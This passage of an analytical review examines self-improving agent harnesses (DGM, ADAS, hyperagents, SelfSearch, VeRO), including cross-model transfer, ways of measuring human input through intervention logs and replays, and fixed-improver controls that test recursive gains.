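In *VeRO*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) study coding agents that improve other agents, and they are less optimistic. Their system gives an improver the agent's code, records of its attempts and a fixed number of evaluations. It prevents the improver from changing which model the agent uses, since switching to a stronger one would trivially raise the score. Their announcement reports 105 optimization runs on five benchmarks and lists "fragile cross-model generalization" among the main weaknesses. The later conference paper counts 120 runs, presumably because it adds 15 with GEPA.

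The transfer experiment was much smaller than those totals suggest. The original runs all used GPT-4.1 mini as the executor's model. To test transfer, Ursekar and colleagues took the best harnesses that two improvers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, had written for four of the benchmarks and ran them with other models, in 22 combinations of harness and model. The score rose in twelve, fell in nine and stayed the same in one. The average change was about +2 points, but it was close to zero without two large gains on TAU-Bench Retail, where an agent handles customer-service requests for a shop.

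Six of the nine declines come from two harnesses that GPT-5.2-Codex wrote, one for GAIA, whose questions take several steps of research, and one for TAU-Bench Retail. Ursekar and colleagues note that these optimizations had produced no gains with GPT-4.1 mini in the first place. Their declines are therefore weak evidence about whether good harnesses transfer. Of the other 16 combinations, 12 improved and three got worse.

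The harnesses by Sonnet 4.5 give a clearer picture. The table shows the change in percentage points with each model, and a dash marks combinations that Ursekar and colleagues didn't test:

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 mini (used in the search) | GPT-4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-Bench Retail | +34 | +24 | +22 | – | – | – |
| GAIA | +13 | +7 | – | −6 | +5 | +8 |
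| SimpleQA (factual questions) | +11 | +2 | – | 0 | – | – |
| GPQA (science questions) | +5 | +2 | −5 | – | +4 | −7 |

The gain shrinks every time the harness moves to another model. Luck probably explains some of the drop, because the first column shows the best of three runs and the others show a new measurement of that winner. The rest of the drop suggests that part of each harness suited GPT-4.1 mini specifically. One likely reason is that these improvers mostly rewrote prompts, and wording that corrects one model's habit may not help a model without that habit.

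With test sets of roughly 80 to 115 tasks, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. In the transfer columns, only the two TAU-Bench Retail results are clearly larger than that. "Fragile" fairly describes the average harness in this study, but on the other three benchmarks the evidence that harnesses hurt is about as weak as the evidence that they help. The large gains on TAU-Bench Retail show that a harness can keep about two thirds of its value with a much stronger model from a different company.

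Results elsewhere vary in size but are mostly positive. In *HarnessCompass* (2026), for instance, a harness evolved with GPT-5.4 raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 70.2% to 73.6% on tasks the search hadn't used.

### How a harness loses value as models improve

A harness that helps today's model may do little for the next one. The simplest reason is that the new model no longer makes a mistake the harness corrects. For example, the DGM's best SWE-bench agent checks whether its proposed patch is empty or changes only test files, and if so it tries again, up to three attempts in all. This check helps only if the model sometimes submits such patches.

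*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) separates the parts of a harness that make up for a model's weaknesses, such as detailed step-by-step instructions, from the parts that organize the work or control how much text each agent has to read. The first kind tends to become unnecessary as models improve, while the second doesn't obviously depend on the model's strength. An auditor can use this distinction to guess which parts of an evolved harness will last before running any tests.

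The gain can also shrink because a stronger model has fewer failures left to fix. To check for this, we can divide the gain by the failure rate in the seed harness, which gives the share of failures that the evolved harness removes: (b − a)/(100 − a) for the old model and (d − c)/(100 − c) for the new one. *StarHarness* (2026) has suitable data from three benchmarks of business and IT tasks. Its harness evolved with GPT-5.4, and the researchers then ran it unchanged with GPT-5.5. The next table includes the DGM's results for comparison:

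| Benchmark | Models | Gain with first model | Gain with second model | Failures removed, first model | Failures removed, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITBench | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | 35.0 | 27.9 | 58% | 57% |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | 20.4 | 10.7 | 27% | 17% |
| AutomationBench | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | 26.1 | 25.3 | 61% | 63% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30.0 | 40.5 | 38% | 50% |
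| Polyglot | o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.5 | 1.2 | 19% | 2% |

On ITBench, the score rose from 40.0% with GPT-5.4 and the baseline harness to 78.7% with GPT-5.5 and the evolved harness. The harness change accounts for 31.45 of those 38.7 points and the model change for 7.25. The interaction is −7.1 points because the evolved harness removed nearly the same share of both models' failures, and GPT-5.5 had fewer failures to begin with.

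The harness seems to have lost value on EnterpriseOps-Gym, but the decline could be due to extra reasoning, since GPT-5.5 ran there with high reasoning effort and GPT-5.4 with medium. The two-by-two table is supposed to exclude this kind of mismatch.

An outdated harness can also do harm. *Training with Harnesses* (2026) trained a model to work without its harness by teaching it the behavior the harness had produced. On a legal benchmark, the model learned to recall possible criminal charges and compare them with the facts in both directions. Reattaching the old harness replaced this with a one-way search, and the cases it retrieved often clustered around obvious but wrong charges.

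Loops that train the model's weights need particular care because every training step produces a new base model. *JoMoHa* (2026) describes one such loop on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. Without the harness, success fell from 82.5% with the earlier weights to 48.0% with the later ones, so the training itself caused a 34.5-point drop. Anyone who looked only at scores with the harness attached could have attributed the whole decline to the harness. The old harness did lower the later model's performance further. In one task, the later model succeeded in 14 turns without the harness but reached the 50-turn limit with it, because the harness failed to register that an object was already clean.

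Training can also make a model depend on its harness. *CoTrace* (2026) changes the model and harness together. After training on examples, its model solved 24.7% of SWE-bench Lite in mini-SWE-agent, apparently 10 points less than before training. The same model solved 35.0% with the harness that had evolved alongside it. Most of the difference probably came from producing a patch more often, as attempts that ended without one fell from 155 to 64. The training can therefore look harmful or harmless depending on which harness is used to measure it.

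Stronger models sometimes gain more from a better harness than weaker ones do. In the DGM's SWE-bench run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained more than its predecessor. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), the stronger model in each family also gained more from evolution, while GPT-5.6 Luna's changes to its own harness lowered its average score by 9.23 points. But each model in that study wrote its own edits, so the stronger models may have gained more because they wrote better ones. Lin and colleagues gave different executors the same improvers and found that a mid-strength model benefited most.

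Nobody yet has a good estimate of how quickly evolved harnesses go out of date. *DarwinX* (2026) describes a harness edit as "dead weight" once the model has learned the behavior. Its outlook section calls for measuring how much of a harness survives a change of base model, and how many rounds of search the new model needs when it starts from the old archive instead of from scratch. The results would show whether harness evolution has to be repeated for every new model. For loops that change both the model and the harness, the paper suggests alternately changing one while keeping the other fixed. Each pair of changes would then supply three of the four scores for a two-by-two table of old and new models and harnesses, and one extra run would supply the last.

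## Measuring what people put in before and during the run

Swap tests and two-by-two tables can separate one model's contribution from another's, but they usually can't detect what people contributed. If the same engineers wrote the seed agent, the prompts and the selection rule for every run, comparing the runs can't isolate the effect of their work, so an experimenter has to vary the human input to measure it.

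It helps to sort human input by when it happens. Before the run, people design the seed agent and its tools, decide what the improver may edit, put hints in the prompts and choose the benchmark. During the run, they may restart it, repair broken code, reword a prompt or discard a branch. Afterwards, they choose which run to report. Most input from before the run survives in files that an auditor can read, but a repair made during the run may leave no trace.

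### Searching with and without hand-designed agents

Hu and colleagues varied the seeds directly in ADAS. Their standard search on four question-answering benchmarks starts from an archive of seven agents that people designed. For example, one criticizes and revises its own answers, and another has several models debate. They also ran the search with an empty archive:

| Benchmark | Best hand-designed agent | Search with seeds | Search without seeds |
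|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading, F1 score) | 65.8 | 79.4 | 73.9 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 39.0% | 53.4% | 67.5% |
| MMLU (questions on many subjects) | 65.9% | 69.6% | 68.5% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 31.6% | 34.6% | 32.7% |

On DROP, the search beat the best hand-designed agent by 13.6 points with seeds and 8.1 without them, so the seeds account for about 40% of the gain. On MMLU and GPQA, the differences between the searches with and without seeds are well within the margin of error.

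On MGSM, the search did 14.1 points better without seeds. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4, the improver, explored a wider range of strategies when it had no ready-made patterns to follow. El and colleagues' comparison fits this explanation, since their improver also did worse on mathematics when it saw all the earlier agents from its own run. Seeds don't always help, so an auditor should not always subtract them from the result.

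The margins of error, about 3.5 points on MGSM, come from resampling the test questions. They show how precisely Hu and colleagues measured each final agent, but not how much the score would vary if the search were repeated from the same start. Each score appears to come from a single search. If repeated searches had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, as the DGM's did on Polyglot, the difference between two searches would have a standard deviation of 3.3 points, and the MGSM gap would be very hard to explain by luck. If the standard deviation were 10 points, which a third of the combinations in the Meta-Agent Challenge exceeded, the difference would have a standard deviation of 14.1 points, the same size as the gap. A search on these benchmarks cost about $300, so five searches from each start would cost about $3,000 and would probably show whether luck explains the MGSM gap.

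### What an empty start still contains

The search that started with an empty archive still relied on a lot of human work. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a framework of fewer than 100 lines that queries the model, formats prompts and passes results between modules. GPT-4 only had to write one function. Each module in the framework has a setting for the role the model should play, which makes it easy to write an agent with several experts. A comment in the printed framework shows a sample prompt from a module named "Chain-of-Thought", including the instruction to think step by step. If GPT-4 saw that comment, it saw part of a hand-designed agent even when the archive was empty.

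The main prompt also tells GPT-4 that it is "deeply familiar with prompting techniques" and encourages it to draw on academic papers. This is a sensible way to get good agents, but GPT-4 had probably read about most of the seven designs in training, so removing them from the archive doesn't stop it from using them.

An experimenter can vary the framework by replacing it with a bare function for calling the model and deleting the sample prompt. Experimenters can't remove what GPT-4 learned in training, but they can estimate how much it matters. One way is to ask GPT-4 for designs without showing it any archive or scores, and compare the best one with the result of a full search. Another is to check each part of the winning agent against papers published before the model's training ended. A match makes it hard to credit the search with inventing that part, though it doesn't prove that the model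 copied the idea.

People can also affect the gain by leaving something out of the seed agent. The agent in *SelfSearch* comes from the DGM's released code and has the same crude editor. In the GPT search, one lineage took only two generations to add exact text replacement and viewing by line range, the editing features that the DGM had found. The researchers acknowledge that these tools resemble designs already known to work well for coding agents.

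Part of the gain in both systems therefore comes from restoring features that a typical engineer would have included, and that people did give the initial hyperagent. To measure that part, the experimenter can add these well-known features to the seed agent by hand, score it, and then run the loop from there.

### Hints in the prompts

The DGM's diagnosis prompt, which Zhang and colleagues reprint in the hyperagents paper, includes advice on designing tools. The tools o1 proposes should work on any repository, and o1 should propose changing an existing tool rather than adding a new one if that would be enough.

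This advice doesn't name a feature, but a diagnoser looking for an existing tool to improve would probably pick the crude editor, since the seed agent's only other tool was a shell. The DGM might have improved its editor without the advice, because working with whole files causes obvious trouble in long logs. A run with the advice deleted would show whether it mattered. Another run could add advice that points elsewhere, such as toward the wording of the agent's prompt, to test whether the proposals follow it.

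SelfSearch steers its capability and adaptive lineages more explicitly, through "search directions". Both lineages start from the same agent and receive the same records, but one paragraph of their instructions differs. The capability direction includes advice to "prefer a working mechanism over additional instructions", while the adaptive direction warns against relying on keywords or a fixed workflow.

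The agents followed these directions at first. In the first generation of the GPT search, the capability lineage added the text-replacement tool and the adaptive lineage added instructions for revising plans and recovering from failures. Then the lineages began to converge, presumably because the agents in each could read the other's records. The adaptive lineage had text replacement by the second generation, and the capability lineage had plan revision by the third.

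Since only one paragraph differs, comparing the final agents gives a rough measure of what that paragraph did:

| Benchmark | Executor's model | Initial agent | Capability direction | Adaptive direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (120 tasks) | GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.0% | 77.5% | 75.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (120 tasks) | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.7% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (60 tasks) | GPT-5.6 Luna | 53.3% | 60.0% | 58.3% |
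| SWE-bench Multilingual (60 tasks) | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 68.3% | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) | GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.8% | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.2% | 73.0% | 71.9% |

The only large difference is on Terminal-Bench with Luna, where the capability agent solved nine more tasks than the adaptive agent. If one task outcome in five changes between runs, a gap of nine is about twice the standard deviation of the difference. With six comparisons, luck alone would produce at least one difference that large nearly one time in five. The choice between these two directions probably had a small effect on most of the scores, though the exchange of records may have hidden a larger one. The table can't show what having a direction added, because both lineages had one. Measuring that would take a third lineage with only the general goal, run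 in a separate search so that it couldn't copy the others.

### Adapting the DGM to tasks outside coding

Zhang and colleagues came closest to measuring human input directly when they compared the DGM's original instructions with the ones they rewrote by hand for paper review and robot rewards. In the robot task, the agent writes a reward function, the formula that scores the robot's behavior during training. Agents practiced by designing rewards for walking forward, and in the test they had to design one that makes the robot raise its torso as high as possible.

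These are the median test scores from five runs of 100 iterations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Agent | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent, no search | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| DGM, original instructions | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| DGM, rewritten instructions | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
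| Solution written by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

At face value, the rewritten instructions account for all of the DGM's improvement on both tasks. The original prompt calls for a plan to improve the agent's "coding ability" and has places for a GitHub issue, a patch and hidden tests, none of which exist in paper review. The rewritten prompt includes the code of the agent that does the task, a description of the task and a report of the results, and it allows changes to that agent. The two prompts are otherwise nearly the same.

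The printed template has no advice on judging papers or designing rewards, although the task description could contain some. Much of what people contributed therefore seems to have been the right files and the right goal for the diagnoser. That was essential, but it's different from supplying the insight behind a better agent. The comparison measures how badly the loop does with the wrong instructions, not how much the loop depends on human expertise once the instructions fit.

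For paper review, we can estimate how much of the score came from answering in the right format. One hyperagent recorded that one of its earlier agents had 61% accuracy and recognized 64% of accepted papers and 58% of rejected ones, which implies that conferences had accepted about half of the papers in the set. Random guesses in the right format would therefore score about 50%, which leaves only 9 of the customized DGM's 59 points for judging papers better than chance. The robot task shows more clearly what the new instructions made possible, because a reward function can run without training the robot to do anything useful.

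Hyperagents show that people didn't have to write these instructions. They have no separate instruction step and did at least as well as the customized DGM on both tasks, although the differences aren't statistically significant. People still supplied the practice tasks, the scoring and the search rules.

### Changes that people make between runs

Researchers rarely get a loop working on the first attempt, and what they learn from failed attempts ends up in the next version. *SelfSearch* describes this unusually clearly. The researchers ran pilot searches, read the improver's transcripts and code changes, and revised the goal and the design guidance. They didn't test the pilot agents on benchmarks, and they finalized both texts before starting the searches they report.

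Those precautions kept benchmark results from influencing the texts, but the researchers still diagnosed the agents' failures. For example, the guidance for DeepSeek includes an instruction to check the exact form of the tool call the agent expects to produce, since a valid implementation may not be enough. This instruction seems to come from a pilot in which the model built a working tool and then failed to call it properly. If the researchers kept the texts from the first pilot, an auditor could rerun the search with them to measure how much such lessons helped.

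Hu and colleagues did something similar with ADAS. They collected the improver's common programming mistakes, put them in its prompt as examples to avoid, and found that the generated code got better.

People also changed the search procedure between the DGM and hyperagents. The DGM's formula for choosing parents fixes the midpoint of the performance term at a score of 50%, while the hyperagents formula uses the average score of the three best agents so far. Suppose that average is 70%, and two agents with equal numbers of children score 60% and 70%. The DGM's formula makes the better agent about 1.2 times as likely to become a parent, and the new formula makes it about 1.9 times as likely. The search can therefore keep favoring the best agents even when all the scores are high. Comparing the two systems as a sequence of self-improvements would credit the agents with this change too.

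### Keeping an intervention log

Changes people make during a run are harder to reconstruct. EURISKO's user interpreted its output and pruned its rules by hand, so later readers can't separate his contribution from the program's. Modern systems record much more of what the software does. For hyperagents, Zhang and colleagues log and publish all prompts, tool calls, outputs, code changes, failures and evaluation results. They say people oversaw every experiment, but they don't list those people's decisions among the things they logged.

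An intervention log fills this gap. For the bug-fixing agent from the first section, whose operator deleted a broken tool after the sixth round, an entry could look like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who intervened? | An engineer who helped write the seed agent |
| When? | After round six had finished and before round seven began |
| What had they seen? | All scores so far and the transcripts from rounds five and six, but not the hidden tests |
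| What did they change? | They deleted the file-search tool and one line of the prompt that mentioned it (exact changes attached) |
| Why? | The tool had crashed in nine of the last fifty attempts |
| What did they save? | The harness and archive from just before the change, the model versions and all settings |

What a person had seen matters as much as what they did, because someone who has read the hidden tests can pass on information about them through an edit that looks harmless. The log should also record when someone checked the results and changed nothing, because letting a run continue is a choice too, especially if the same person would have stopped it after a bad round.

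People forget to log their changes, so the program that runs the loop should check for unlogged ones. It can compute a fingerprint of every file at the end of each round and compare it with the file's fingerprint at the start of the next. Any difference without a log entry is an undocumented intervention. SelfSearch already has most of what this requires, since its runtime saves the agent's source code from before and after each modification where the agent can't edit it.

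### Replaying a run without the intervention

If the experimenter saved a copy of the run just before an intervention, they can rerun the remaining rounds without the intervention. They need several replays with it and several without it, because replays from the same point will differ by chance. The original run shouldn't serve as the comparison, since its result may have been lucky.

Suppose five replays with the tool deleted end with 31, 33, 30, 32 and 31 bugs repaired, and five with the tool kept end with 30, 31, 28, 32 and 29. The averages are 31.4 and 30.0, so deleting the tool seems to have added 1.4 repairs. The standard error of that difference is about 0.9, which makes the result inconclusive. With eight replays of each kind and the same variation, a difference of 1.4 would be about two standard errors.

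Replays are cheaper than full runs because they start partway through. At about $5 per agent evaluation, replaying the last 20 of the 80 iterations in a DGM run on Polyglot would cost about $100, and sixteen replays would cost about $1,600, plus the cost of diagnosis and editing.

The final score can miss part of what an intervention did. In some replays, the agent may delete the broken tool without help in round eight and catch up by round ten. The engineer would then have saved the agent two rounds of work but taught it nothing it couldn't have found out alone. Recording how many rounds each replay needs to reach a given score would show this saving.

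A second test asks whether the result depended on a particular person. The experimenter gives other engineers the saved copy and exactly the information the first person had, then lets them decide whether and how to intervene. They shouldn't know what the first person changed or how the run ended. If most of them delete the tool, the intervention needed only ordinary competence. If only the engineer who helped write the seed agent spots the problem, the run depended on scarce knowledge, and another laboratory might not get the same result.

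A written rule, such as deleting any tool that crashes in more than 10% of attempts, is worth including as one of the "people". If the rule does as well as the engineers, the experimenter can build it into the loop. It would then count as part of the design from before the run, and nobody would have to intervene when the next tool breaks.

### Restarts and the choice of which run to report

Restarting a run after a power failure does no harm if it continues from where it stopped, but restarting because the early scores looked poor is a form of selection. It has the same effect as doing several runs and publishing the best. If scores from repeated runs follow a normal distribution, the best of two runs is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of three 0.85 and the best of five 1.16.

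Reporting the best of five runs would add about 2.7 points for a loop as consistent as the DGM on Polyglot. It would add almost 12 points for a loop with a standard deviation of 10 points, which is more than many of the gains in this field. Reporting every run started, including the abandoned ones and why each was stopped, fixes this.

Rules fixed in advance also help. Zhang and colleagues ran each method in the hyperagents paper five times and reported medians. The SelfSearch researchers evaluated the last agent in each lineage rather than the generation with the best benchmark score. However, they ran only one full search per model family and say further work should check how consistent the gains are. Even trivial edits after a run are worth disclosing. Hu and colleagues, for instance, note that they renamed a discovered agent because its generated name was confusing.

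### How much human input the next gain needs

Some researchers would object that counting all this human input holds agents to a standard that no engineer meets. In the DGM paper, Zhang and colleagues note that transformers, the basis of current language models, grew out of years of earlier work on neural networks. The inventors of transformers still get credit for their contribution, even though they had read that work. Hu and colleagues likewise see ADAS's ability to build on existing human work as a strength, and they suggest giving future searches more of that work, such as search tools and existing agent frameworks.

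No agent improves without any human input, so it is more useful to ask how much new human input each further gain needs. People build a seed agent once, and every later gain can draw on it. Instructions that someone must rewrite for each new kind of task require more work as the system spreads to new uses, and people may have to keep making repairs during a run for as long as the loop continues.

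The experimenter can record both the score and the hours people spend. Suppose the bug-fixing agent's seed took 40 hours to write and the engineers spent another three hours on the run, which gained 24 points. That is 8 points per hour of human work during the run. Timing matters too, because an agent that needed all three hours in the first two rounds is more promising than one that needed help in every round. The hours should include work on pilot runs, or a team could make its system look independent by doing all its steering before the official start.

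The starting point still matters. The first gains may come easily because people left out an obvious tool or because the model remembers a published design, but both sources eventually run out. Future progress depends on the rate of improvement after that, so a run that starts from the best agent people have built is more informative than one that starts from a bare seed.

Zhang and colleagues, for example, had hyperagents grade solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The basic initial agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and the search that started from it reached a median of 61.0% after 200 iterations. ProofAutoGrader, a grader people had designed, already scored 67.0% on the same 100 test problems. The search reached 70.0% when it started from ProofAutoGrader and used an improver from earlier runs on paper review and robot rewards.

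The gain shrank from 61 points to 3 when the search began with good human work, and 3 points on 100 problems could easily be luck. On the full benchmark, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.1%, but the average grading error hardly changed, from 0.178 to 0.175. The full benchmark presumably includes the problems used in the search, so the gain on new problems may be smaller. If the 4-point gain is real, it is a better indication of what the loop can add to human work than the 61-point gain. Nobody had to rewrite the improver for mathematics to get it, although people did supply 200 expert-graded solutions for training and validation.

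## Testing whether the improved agent is a better improver

The improver that raised ProofAutoGrader's score came from earlier hyperagent runs on paper review and robot rewards. It may have become better at improving agents during those runs, or been good enough from the start. A rising score doesn't show which, because an improver that never changes can also raise a score for many rounds. The fixed-improver control tests this by having the seed agent write every change.

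### Running the control

In the bug-fixing example, the experimenter first saves a copy of the seed agent. Round one is the same in both runs, since the seed is the only agent. Suppose the edited agent repairs twenty-two bugs and becomes the starting point for round two. In the normal run, this new agent edits its own code, while in the control the saved seed edits it. In each run, the resulting agent attempts the same fifty bugs under the same selection rule, and the loop continues for ten rounds.

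The pseudocode for the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) by Zhang and colleagues reduces the difference to one line. If p is the parent, c its child and g₀ the seed agent, the two versions are

normal run: c = p.modify(p)

control: c = g₀.modify(p)

In the control run, the seed has to edit the parent's code rather than its own. If it went back to its original code each time, no edit could build on an earlier one, and the control would remove the accumulation of edits as well as their use in writing new ones. When the seed edits the parent's code, both runs accumulate good edits and have the same base model, diagnoser, human input and number of rounds. Only the normal run can use the accumulated edits while writing new ones, so the difference between the final scores estimates the recursive gain.

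Researchers have reported this control for three of the systems compared earlier:

| System and benchmark | Seed agent | Fixed improver | Full system | Share of the gain reached with the fixed improver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM, SWE-bench | 20.0% | 39.0% | 50.0% | 63% |
| DGM, Polyglot (50 tasks) | 14.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% | 58% |
| SelfSearch with GPT, SWE-bench | 75.0% | 74.6% | 76.2% | none |
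| SelfSearch with DeepSeek, SWE-bench | 81.7% | 83.8% | 86.7% | 42% |
| Hyperagents, robot rewards | 0.060 | 0.213 | 0.372 | 49% |
| Hyperagents, paper review | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.710 | none |

The full system did better in every row, which is some evidence that improved agents make better improvers. But some rows are much stronger evidence than others, and the two with "none" in the last column are the weakest.

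### Fewer broken agents

Letting improved agents do the editing accounted for 11 points of the DGM's 30-point gain on SWE-bench. With the fixed improver, scores rose in the early rounds and then quickly leveled off, as one would expect if the seed agent could make only the easy fixes.

Improved agents could raise the final score by writing better features or by breaking fewer of the agents they edit. Zhang and colleagues report some evidence on the second. Over 80 rounds, 41 new agents (51.3%) in the full system could still edit code, compared with 26 (32.5%) in the control.

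More working agents give the search more chances to find a good one, but this advantage is small by itself. If agents' scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 41 would beat the best of 26 by about 2 points on average. The real effect could be larger, since every working agent can also become a parent.

The file editor is the most likely reason for the lower breakage. The seed could only overwrite whole files, so a slip while changing a few lines could ruin the rest of the file. Once the DGM had added string replacement, its agents could make further changes more safely. In the control, the seed used the whole-file editor for all 80 rounds, even as the code it edited grew more complicated.

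If this explanation is right, much of the recursive gain came from acquiring one basic tool. That still counts as getting better at improving, but it can only happen once. An experimenter could check by giving the fixed improver a string-replacement tool from the start and changing nothing else. If the control then reached nearly 50%, anyone could have gotten most of the benefit of recursion by giving the seed an ordinary editor.

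The control also leaves part of the improver untested, because o1 presumably proposed the changes in both versions. This may be why researchers disagree about whether the DGM has an evolving improver. *SelfSearch* classifies it as having none, since a separate procedure proposes the modifications, while Zhang and colleagues credit it with one in the hyperagents paper. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the part that edits code evolves but the part that decides what to build doesn't. The 11 points therefore measure only the benefit of better editing.

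A full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, and the control cost about $10,000. Some of the difference came from the full system's success. Agents that could edit code went on to fifty more tasks, which cost about $290 per agent at the rates Zhang and colleagues give, so 15 more working agents would account for about $4,400. Strong agents also went on to another 140 tasks and tended to cost more to run.

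With equal spending, the control could have run for about 175 rounds instead of 80. It leveled off early, so the extra rounds might not have helped much, but nobody has reported trying them. Someone deciding how to spend a fixed budget would need that comparison. Zhang and colleagues also report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, so we don't know how much the control's score would vary between runs.

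### Whether the control "should be competitive"

Li, Li and Li (2026), in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, use these results to argue that recursion matters. If a fixed improver had produced the DGM's whole result, they argue, the version without self-improvement "should be competitive", but it isn't. They use the name MetaAI for the pattern in which people build a first system and AI then designs its successors.

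The argument does count against the claim that recursion contributed nothing. But the data also count against the claim that recursion produced the whole result, because the control would then have stayed at 20%, and it reached 39%. Li and colleagues' word "competitive" obscures the wide range between these two extremes. An agent that gets 63% of the gain for less than half the cost may be quite competitive for some purposes.

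Li and colleagues didn't run the DGM again, so their argument has the same uncertainty as the original results. Their own conclusion is more careful than the step about the control. They say that improved descendants and the archive of earlier agents both seem to contribute. Arranging the DGM's scores by these two ingredients helps to show how they interact:

| Who writes the changes | With an archive | Keeping only the latest working agent |
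|---|---|---|
| Improved agents | SWE-bench 50.0%, Polyglot 38.0% | SWE-bench 23.0%, Polyglot 14.0% |
| Seed agent | SWE-bench 39.0%, Polyglot 28.0% | Not reported |

Without the archive, recursion gained only 3 points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot, while the fixed improver with an archive gained 19 and 14. Recursion also added little when the search kept its archive but always chose the best agent as the parent. That version scored 39.7% and 30.0%, about the same as the fixed-improver control, even though improved agents wrote its changes.

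One reason may be that a bad self-edit leaves a worse agent, which then has to repair itself. With an archive, the search can go back to an older agent, but a loop that keeps only the latest agent has to continue with the damaged one. In the version without an archive, only 32.5% of new agents could edit code, the same share as in the control. Letting agents edit themselves therefore didn't make the editing more reliable unless the search could also choose among them.

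Running the missing combination, in which the seed agent always edits the latest version, would test this. If it scored above 23% on SWE-bench, recursion without an archive would be harmful on that benchmark. The run would cost about $10,000 on SWE-bench, assuming it costs as much as the other reduced versions, and much less on Polyglot.

Li and colleagues also propose a small experiment, MetaAI-Mini, for others to run. It uses the first ten problems of HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, and five rounds of changes. The experiment keeps a new version only if that version solves more problems than the current one. They have published the code but no results from a real model.

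As described, MetaAI-Mini cannot test whether an improved agent is a better improver, because the agent only solves the exercises. A fixed script calls a language model to write each new version of the agent. This is already a fixed-improver design, so an experimenter would have to add a version in which the current agent writes its successor and compare the two. Ten problems would also be too few, because a difference as large as the DGM's 11 points would be about one problem.

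### Agents that build tools for improving agents

SelfSearch's comparison is cleaner in some respects. The search has no separate diagnoser, so its control holds the whole improver fixed, including the choice of what to change. The search also doesn't select agents by benchmark score, so a version that produces more working agents doesn't get more chances to select one that scored well by luck.

In each round, the agent receives an editable copy of its own code and read-only records of the two previous editing sessions, one from each lineage. The records include the earlier agents' reasoning, tool calls, mistakes and code changes. The agent decides what to change, edits the code, checks its edits, and hands over to its successor. In the control, the seed agent does the editing in all ten rounds, using the same kind of records and working on the latest code in each lineage.

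As in the transfer tests, Sol or V4 Pro edits and the weaker Luna or V4 Flash attempts the tasks. No reported condition, including the controls, uses one model for both roles. SelfSearch can show whether a better harness helps Sol or V4 Pro edit, but not that Luna or V4 Flash could have produced the gain alone, because a stronger model wrote every change.

Its differences are also small. These are the numbers of tasks solved out of 120, calculated from the percentages in *SelfSearch*:

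| Version | GPT, capability | GPT, adaptive | DeepSeek, capability | DeepSeek, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed agent | 90 | 90 | 98 | 98 |
| Evolving improver, no records | 90 | 88 | 99 | 102 |
| Fixed improver, with records | 88 | 91 | 99 | 102 |
| Evolving improver, with records | 93 | 90 | 104 | 104 |

With DeepSeek, the full system solved seven more tasks than the control across the two lineages. With GPT, it solved four more, although the fixed improver solved one more task in the adaptive lineage. Differences this small can easily occur by chance, so the GPT result is close to uninformative and the DeepSeek result is weak evidence for a recursive gain.

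In the DeepSeek columns, though, taking away the records had the same effect as keeping the improver fixed, and each change removed more than half of the gain. An evolving improver may need good information about past attempts to make much use of its new abilities, just as the DGM's improved agents needed an archive. The GPT scores are compatible with this, but they are too close together to add much support.

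The GPT search also includes a well-documented case of an agent building a tool solely to improve agents. In the sixth round, the adaptive lineage added a tool for reading the long records of earlier sessions. In the seventh, its successor used this reader to study the capability lineage's record, then copied a text-search tool and its tests from that lineage. The capability lineage copied the reader in the same round. While using the reader, the agents found that several short excerpts could add up to an answer too long to handle. They later added an overall limit, filters, and links between each tool call and its result.

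This is literally recursion, because one agent's invention changed how later agents worked, but it doesn't show that the later agents made better improvements. From the sixth round on, about four rounds in each GPT lineage went into adding or refining the reader, which neither final agent used on the benchmarks. So the GPT agents spent much of their effort on a skill that couldn't directly raise their final scores, though this arguably fit the goal they were given, which was to get better at improving agents.

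Such an investment might pay off only after more rounds, which a longer search could test. Ten rounds of the current search cost $6.52 in model usage with GPT and $4.03 with DeepSeek. Testing the two final agents on 120 tasks adds a few dollars, so a complete repeat costs less than $9. If the control costs about the same, ten repeats of each would cost less than $200 per model family. For a similar sum, an experimenter could have Luna do the editing as well, which would add the missing condition with one model in both roles.

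### When the seed scores zero

The paper-review result for hyperagents looks like the strongest evidence of recursion. After 100 rounds, the median score was still zero with a fixed improver but reached 0.710 with an evolving one. However, correcting the format of the seed agent's answers could account for about 0.50 of that gain, so most of the difference could depend on whether the improver found one small fix.

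The fixed improver usually didn't find it, which is still informative. It could look up the earlier results, but it had no instruction to check them for a common fault. An improver that learns to read those results and notice that every answer fails has learned something useful. But the 71 points don't measure how much better it became at judging what a paper reviewer needs.

The robot task is more informative, because the seed could occasionally write a reward function that worked. The fixed improver raised the score from 0.060 to 0.213, about half the full gain. The format problem may have interfered here too, because agents had to pass a short screening on both tasks before a full evaluation on either. An agent with good reward functions but badly formatted reviews got zero for the remaining robot tasks, which made it harder to identify as a promising agent during the search.

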